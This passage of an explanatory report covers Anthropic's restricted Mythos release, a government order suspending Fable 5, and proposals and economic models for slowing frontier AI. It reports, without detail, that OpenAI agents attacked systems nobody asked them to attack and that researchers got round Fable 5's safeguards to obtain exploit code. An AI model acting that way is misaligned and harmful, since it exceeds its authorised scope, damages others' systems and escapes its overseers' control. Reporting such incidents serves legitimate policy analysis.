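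Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for giving defenders a head start. It gave access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay by the token.

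Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for everyone on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

Fable 5 has safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by distillation. When they flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Glasswing partners could move to Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the safeguards against hacking.

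| Model | Who could use it | Price per million input / output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more from June | $25 / $125, after free credits |
| Fable 5, from 9 June | Everyone | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5, from 9 June | Glasswing partners | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5.2, the current version | Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists | From $8 / $40 |

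During those nine weeks, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview but kept releasing better models to the public. Its best public model was Opus 4.6 when it announced Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 when it launched Fable 5.

### Whether the hacking ability was real

Some people suspected Anthropic was exaggerating. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one sceptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders couldn't test the model and it was unclear how much human help it had received.

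The most thorough check is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June. It treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

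Earlier comparisons had made the two models look equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Several benchmarks were also so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of searching, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort called Daybreak. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked open-source software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools.

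Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The evidence is strongest for the model's ability to exploit flaws, which matters most for restricting access because it is the ability attackers most need. Anthropic may have overstated how much better its model was at finding flaws, but it had reason to be careful.

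### What the delay cost

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. Fable 5 was on sale for about three days of the second quarter, so nearly all of that quarter's revenue came from other models. Run-rate revenue was $30 billion in early April, according to Fortune (2026), and passed $47 billion in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*.

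These figures are consistent with the delay having cost Anthropic little, but they don't show the actual cost, which depends on how much Anthropic would have earned by selling Mythos Preview to everyone. That amount is unknown. Nine weeks of revenue at the second-quarter rate is about $8 billion. If a general release had raised sales by 5%, Anthropic gave up about $400 million in revenue. If it had raised them by 20%, Anthropic gave up about $1.6 billion, more than its operating profit for the quarter, though part of that would have been spent on serving the extra customers.

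Revenue growth is a poor guide to the cost of holding back a model. Revenue grew much more slowly in the third quarter than in the second, even though Fable 5 was on sale throughout. Other things clearly had a large effect on sales in both quarters, so the second quarter's fast growth doesn't prove that holding back a model was free, just as the third quarter's slow growth doesn't prove that releasing one was harmful.

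Anthropic had enough cash to survive either loss. A developer with less money might have needed the extra sales to pay for its next model.

Anthropic's lead in model quality probably helped as well. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 scored four points higher than any other model on Artificial Analysis' index when it came out, and that the next-best model was Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. By that measure, Anthropic already sold the best public model just before the launch. The ranking is from June, however, so it doesn't show how far ahead Anthropic's public models were in April.

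Waiting also had a commercial benefit. Rivals couldn't train their own models on the answers of a model they weren't allowed to use.

### Other reasons to wait

According to Adepu, OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it lacked the compute to offer a model that large. OpenAI had a reason to say this, since it was competing with Anthropic for investors' money. But Anthropic really was short of compute, as it showed in May when it began renting SpaceX's chips at a high price.

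When compute is scarce, the main cost of serving a model is what the same machines could have earned doing something else, which economists call opportunity cost. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* describes how large cloud companies must choose between using their machines for customers and for their own projects. As a hypothetical example, suppose Mythos needs five times as much machine time per answer as Opus. If every machine is already busy, Anthropic gains from selling Mythos only if customers pay more than five times as much per answer as they do for Opus.

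Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 fits this explanation. Customers who paid by usage got full access immediately, but subscription plans were due to lose the model after two weeks unless there was enough capacity. Fable 5 also cost 60% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run such models by June, or it may have priced Mythos Preview high because it had little capacity to sell.

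Compute can't fully explain why Anthropic restricts some models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model and should cost about the same to run, yet Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and restricted Mythos 5. It still restricts Mythos 5.2. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, which suggests that the launch depended at least partly on those safeguards.

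In April, safety and scarce compute were both reasons to wait, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. Anthropic might have restricted Mythos Preview even with plenty of spare compute. But the shortage meant that restricting the model cost much less revenue, because Anthropic could sell its capacity to customers of its other models.

Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. A company might make the same announcement whether it wanted to look powerful or was worried about its model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after filing confidentially for its stock market listing, so the attention came at a useful time. The $100 million of credits was under 1% of second-quarter revenue, which would be a modest advertising budget. The outside tests do show that the announcement had some substance.

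Income from restricted access was probably negligible. Even if partners had paid for everything the credits covered, their payments would have added less than 1% to revenue for the quarter. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are far more important to Anthropic as suppliers of compute than as customers for the model.

### What rivals did in the meantime

OpenAI had GPT-5.5 on the market during this period. Epoch AI's index places it well below Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws, although the confidence intervals overlap. OpenAI responded partly by restricting access too. It limited its models with the strongest hacking abilities to vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

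Google took part in Project Glasswing and had no comparable model on sale because Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. One benchmark that Epoch AI used requires a model to complete a simulated attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 17%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark succeeded in none. The gap is large, although the developers reported these results themselves and Gemini 3 Pro was several months older than the other models.

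No rival is known to have put an equally capable hacking model on general sale during the nine weeks, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to keep holding its model back while customers bought one just as strong from OpenAI. That decision would have been much harder, because the restriction would have protected fewer people and lost Anthropic more sales.

But rivals were catching up. By the end of June, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-5.6, which the American government had asked it to limit to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Epoch AI's central estimates put Mythos Preview about four months ahead of GPT-5.5. If Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in hacking was about the same, restricting Mythos Preview for a year would have done little to protect defenders after the first four months or so, unless OpenAI also restricted its models.

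### The government takes Fable 5 offline

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order, effective immediately, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

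Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. The government acted after learning of the researchers' report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner.

Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer. Its own tests showed that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. This is Anthropic's side of the story, and the government hasn't published its reasoning in similar detail. If Anthropic's tests are right, taking Fable 5 offline did little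 to keep this ability from attackers.

The order also came during a wider conflict between the administration and Anthropic. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the same administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of concern about national security. Fortune (2026) reported that others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own model as too dangerous to release. If they were right, Anthropic lost sales in June because of the warnings that had brought it publicity in April.

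On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Before that, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made the restored product slightly less useful to customers.

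Anthropic's money made little difference during those 19 days. The company could pay people to build a better classifier and keep paying for its compute without income from Fable 5, but it couldn't buy permission to sell the model. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5 throughout.

After the interruption, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that Anthropic's chance of listing on the stock market by late May 2027 had fallen from about 88% to 78%, mainly because regulators would want to examine the new risk. Anthropic listed well before then, but it warned investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

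Anthropic then promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. Such testing could delay a launch no matter how much money the developer has. But a developer loses fewer customers from a delay if its rivals must wait too, which is also relevant to Amodei's later call for the industry to slow down.

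### A longer delay with less money: GPT-2

OpenAI had held back a model seven years earlier, when the company was much smaller. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version about a twelfth the size because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

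OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 lasted almost nine months, about four times as long as the gap between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. OpenAI had very little revenue and far less cash than Anthropic has now. It could wait because it wasn't selling GPT-2, had no paying users to lose, and had no compute contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer therefore doesn't need to be rich to delay a release, but money matters more once it has large bills and expects the new model to help pay them.

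Cheap compute made the GPT-2 restriction less effective. In August 2019 two researchers published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Very few organisations could afford to copy Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's restriction was harder to get around. High costs help a leading developer keep a dangerous ability from the public for a few months, but they can't stop OpenAI or Google from building a similar model.

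The two releases also differed in how easily the developer could correct a mistake. Once OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, it couldn't take them back. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 on machines that it or its cloud partners control, so it can change the safeguards or switch the model off. Being able to respond in these ways let it launch Fable 5 even though it expected some users to get around the safeguards.

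## The 2026 proposal to slow down, and what models of competition predict

When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, it delayed the release of one finished model. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that all the leading developers slow down the development of new models, which would be harder to do.

### Three steps, one of them taken alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

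He proposed that developers take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders check that they had, rather than that development halt. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In his view, a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to show the problems researchers now need to study.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's | Anthropic committed to this alone |
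| Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress | The whole industry, with government support |
| Democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones | Governments |

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators make it possible to check whether a developer keeps a promise to slow down, but they don't slow anything down themselves. Anthropic therefore committed alone to the step that slows it down the least.

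Altman and Musk backed the proposal the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman told staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), also lists Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as a supporter.

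This support committed them to little, because a developer can agree that everyone should slow down and still wait for the others to go first. Employees of the leading companies had described the same problem in July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, and later more than 1,300. They wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown.

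### From voluntary steps to legislation

On 30 November Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which turns to the law. He wrote that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that breaks ranks can put the public at risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles:

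1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, developers might have to wait before using a much stronger model to build its successors.
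5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the last of these, Amodei suggested blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

Amodei also acknowledged a conflict in Anthropic's strategy. He believes a careful developer improves the whole industry, because rivals copy practices that attract staff and customers. The strategy works better for the leading company, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He said Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. The Mythos delay is one plausible example.

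### Whether anyone has slowed down

In November, Anthropic decided on its own to postpone the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from that month to January, although Mowshowitz read its prospectus to mean that it would slow down only with the rest of the industry. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. He said no incident had caused the delay.

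Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building stronger models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. It will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

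This is a real slowdown by one developer, but a small one. Six weeks is 6% to 12% of the year or two that Amodei thinks would help greatly. Smaller research projects continue, and customers can still use all of Anthropic's current models.

Anthropic now also waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on more capable successors. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). If that figure is right, Anthropic is willing to wait four to six times as long when its rivals must wait too, which fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

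The evidence for other developers is weaker. OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in early September to strengthen safeguards, but that was before Amodei's essay appeared, and it delayed a release rather than the development of the next model. Google sped up its releases this autumn, but developers started work on this autumn's models before September, so the release dates can't yet show whether development has slowed since. If it has, release dates in 2027 should reflect it.

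### Why a rich leader might not slow down alone

Anthropic has enough cash to pay for a delay, but it can't stop rivals from using the time. Even a six-week delay could use up most of the time a model typically spends at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Customers might wait a few months for their usual supplier, as Google's customers did in 2026, but probably not a year or two.

A developer that slows down alone also bears all the losses but gets only part of the benefit, because slowing down makes its own next model less dangerous but not its rivals' models. Every leading developer can believe that it is more careful than its rivals. One that believes this even has a safety reason to stay ahead, because falling behind would leave the most capable models in less careful hands.

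### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

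Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much as the team's own, and at an enmity of 1, it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and know each other's capabilities. The leader's capability is 1.0 and the rival's is 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.2. To beat that, the rival needs a safety level below 0.4, which gives it less than a 40% chance of success and an expected value below 0.4. If it lets the leader win, it has an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.4. The rival therefore has no reason to take the risk, and the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 without being overtaken.

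Now suppose the rival's capability is 0.9. If the leader still chose 0.8, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.7, and would much prefer that to the 0.4 it gets by holding back. The leader has to reduce its safety level to 0.2 before the rival stops gaining from a race. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| | Small lead | Large lead |
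|---|---|---|
| Leader's capability | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rival's capability | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Leader's safety level | 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Chance of disaster | 80% | 20% |

Money has no direct role here. A commercial lead would make the leader safer only if it produced a larger capability lead, and even the richest developers have only short capability leads today.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk is lowest when no team knows its own capability or that of the others. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2.

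| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut precautions. A team with no information must choose one safety level for every situation, and with two teams, cutting precautions is too unlikely to decide the race for it to be worth the added danger. The order of the last two rows can reverse when enmity is low and capability matters little.

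The model's main assumption, that precautions take time, fits the known facts. Anthropic postponed training to work on safety, and some OpenAI employees wanted more time before GPT-5.2. But the model has a single finish line, and each team makes one choice that it can't revise. Real developers release a new AI model every few weeks and can respond when a rival speeds up or slows down.

### When rivals can respond

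Fudenberg and Koh allow for such responses. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. If the more capable firm moves beyond what safety research can handle, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

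What the firms do depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety research:

- If the danger is low, both firms race, because they earn more that way even after allowing for a possible disaster.
- If the danger is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither wants to slow down while the other keeps racing.
- If the danger is high, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

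In one of their numerical examples of the moderate case, the leader is slightly ahead and just within what safety research can handle. Future profits are measured against the leader's current rate of profit.

| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Both firms race | 0.345 |
| The leader slows down, and the rival slows down too once it has caught up | 0.370 |
| The leader slows down, but the rival keeps racing, so the leader resumes the race | 0.340 |

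The leader gains 7% if its rival eventually joins it and loses 1.5% if it doesn't, so slowing down first is worthwhile if the leader sees more than about a 17% chance that the rival will follow. The exact threshold means little because Fudenberg and Koh chose the numbers as an illustration. But the example shows why non-binding public support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis could matter. If Anthropic took that support as a sign that others might follow, a short delay became more attractive.

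A joint slowdown is harder to sustain when firms can hide their strongest models. Suppose safety research advances at half of full speed and rivals see a model only six months after its developer has built it. A firm that secretly races can then gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone reacts. If the danger is moderate, a long enough delay in seeing rivals' models makes a joint slowdown unstable. Assuming such a delay is realistic, since developers keep strong models to themselves for a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

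Fudenberg and Koh therefore expect embedded evaluators to help, because rivals would learn of a breach sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information increases risk, but the teams in its model can't reward restraint or respond to a breach, so they use information only to decide how hard to race. Evaluators could provide some of the benefits of both disclosure and secrecy by confirming that a developer is keeping to an agreed pace without telling its rivals how capable its models are.

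The model leaves out much of the real situation. There are more than two leading developers, and how fast safety research advances depends partly on how much they spend on it. Developers also disagree about the danger, and those that think it is low have reason to keep racing.

### How much one developer's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) quantifies the difference between slowing down alone and slowing down together. In the model, three developers move from AI that can automate the programming of AI models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. Reaching the second stage early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one developer ruins all three.

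| | Months to the end point | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 | 75% |
| One slows down almost completely and the others respond | Differs by developer | 57% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
| A common rule, with no limit on the delay | 69 | 6% |

When one of the three developers almost stops its research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%. Slowing down alone achieves 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to all three.

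The model explains this through how much a month's delay must reduce the total danger before a developer will accept it. Under a rule common to all developers, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, because the delay only postpones profits by a month. A racing developer counts only a third of the danger it creates, which triples the required reduction to 0.75%. The risk of losing the prize to a rival adds another 7.5 percentage points. In total, the racing developer requires a reduction of about 8.3%, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

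The top row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the pull of the prize until three racing developers in the model matched those figures. The 75% is far above the 5% to 10% that surveys of AI researchers typically find, though those surveys ask a different question. If racing carried a 25% risk, a common rule would reduce it to about 4%. If racing carried a risk below about 12%, the model couldn't explain why developers would race as fast as it assumes.

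The unlimited common rule is also unrealistic, because it leaves only 0.06% of compute for making models more capable. The 12-month limit is closer to Amodei's proposal, and it still reduces the risk more than near-total restraint by one developer does.

The assumption that developers gain from being early fits the evidence that customers move quickly to new models. But the lead on Epoch AI's index changes so often that being first may be worth less than a single lasting prize would be. Sales along the way also have no value in the model. A real developer that does less research can sell the spare compute to customers, so slowing down costs less than Gan assumes.

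On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. It could still help if it led developers to do more safety work. If all three developers in the model spent 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though they would also race faster.

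### Paying for safety without slowing down

A developer can do more safety research without delaying new models by taking the compute from serving customers instead of from capability research. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares these two sources for a single developer that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers.

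A developer could give up customer services worth about two months of normal operation over the 18-month period and do most of the extra safety work early, when the knowledge can protect every later model. The chance of catastrophe would then fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder scenario. New models would still arrive on the same dates.

A rich developer has a clear advantage here. Two months of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace is about $11 billion. Anthropic could pay that from its cash, while OpenAI would need to raise it from investors who are already reluctant. The comparison is rough because lost services differ from lost revenue. The model also represents competitors only as a deadline, so it can't show how many of the neglected customers would leave for a rival.

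The better source of compute depends on how much customers already get. One leading developer's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, Gan finds that capability research is the better source. Taking compute from research delays new models, so the developer again risks falling behind.

Fixed compute contracts probably make a long slowdown more expensive, although this is an inference, not a finding of any of these papers. They may not matter much for a short delay, because Anthropic can sell the compute it doesn't use for training. In its prospectus, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has usually exceeded supply.

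Anthropic would find a slowdown of a year or two harder to afford, because followers would push down the prices of its existing models while its compute bill kept rising. It also warns in the prospectus that it could end up with leased or dedicated equipment that doesn't suit its needs. A joint slowdown would stop rivals from taking its customers with better models. But every developer would still have contracts it signed expecting fast growth, and so would have reason to argue for a weaker limit.

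### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Some critics argue that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits; Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz. Risk assessments, licensed testing and embedded evaluators add costs that a company with large sales can cover more easily than a new one. A limit on speed could also save the leaders from having to outspend each other on research. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

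The objection is strong against licences but weaker against limits on speed. In the invented $300 billion market used earlier to explain Sutton's theory, three companies each spent $100 billion on research and had no profit left. Suppose the law capped research at $50 billion each. The three would each keep $50 billion in profit, which is the critics' point. But the market would have room for six companies, because a newcomer could match the leaders' research for half the money. The cap would protect the original three only if other rules kept newcomers out.

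Amodei's proposals apply to frontier models, so most small developers would avoid the costs. A developer about to reach the frontier would face all of them at once, just when it became a serious competitor. Public funding for tests or fees that rise with revenue could reduce this problem.

A rule that benefits Anthropic can still make AI safer. The critics' argument is a good reason to examine who pays for each requirement and who decides which models may go on sale, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

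### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on prices or limiting what they sell. An agreement to release better models more slowly looks uncomfortably similar, since customers would wait longer for improvements. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

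Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the White House Accord may raise antitrust problems, because its signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards. However, according to guidance from the US Department of Justice, authorities judge qualifying research ventures and work on standards by a "rule of reason", weighing benefits against harm to competition instead of forbidding them outright.

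Gan argues that the law should treat agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. That distinction is sensible but hard to maintain, because slowing research can also affect output and prices. A developer that spends less compute on research can serve more customers, but a joint delay also weakens the competition that has pushed prices down. The model contains no prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain or lose overall.

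Legislation would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other. This may be one reason Amodei moved from industry coordination in September to legislation in November. The change makes the proposal depend on Congress, where Democrats take control in January, and on a president who could veto a bill.

### Developers abroad

American rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whose best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. If American developers lost a year and their Chinese competitors kept their current pace, Chinese developers would take the lead. Amodei calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

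Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. He proposes strict export controls on chips and the equipment for making them, a ban on Chinese access to data centres abroad, better protection of model weights and research secrets, and action against distillation. Some of this might work, because followers would have less to copy if the leaders published and released less. But Chinese developers have stayed close behind the leaders despite years of American export controls. His measures would have to work much better than existing ones to allow a year's delay.

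The alternative is to slow down together. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race is in no country's interest, because it increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. If countries race mainly to stop an adversary from gaining such an advantage, an agreement that holds both sides back would also do that.

That argument depends on each side being able to check what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Racing in secret would be much easier for the two countries than for American companies that all let in outside evaluators. Amodei includes coordination with China in his plan but warns that verifying compliance would be difficult. The two governments have so far set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could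 help after an accident but doesn't let either country check how fast the other is building new models.
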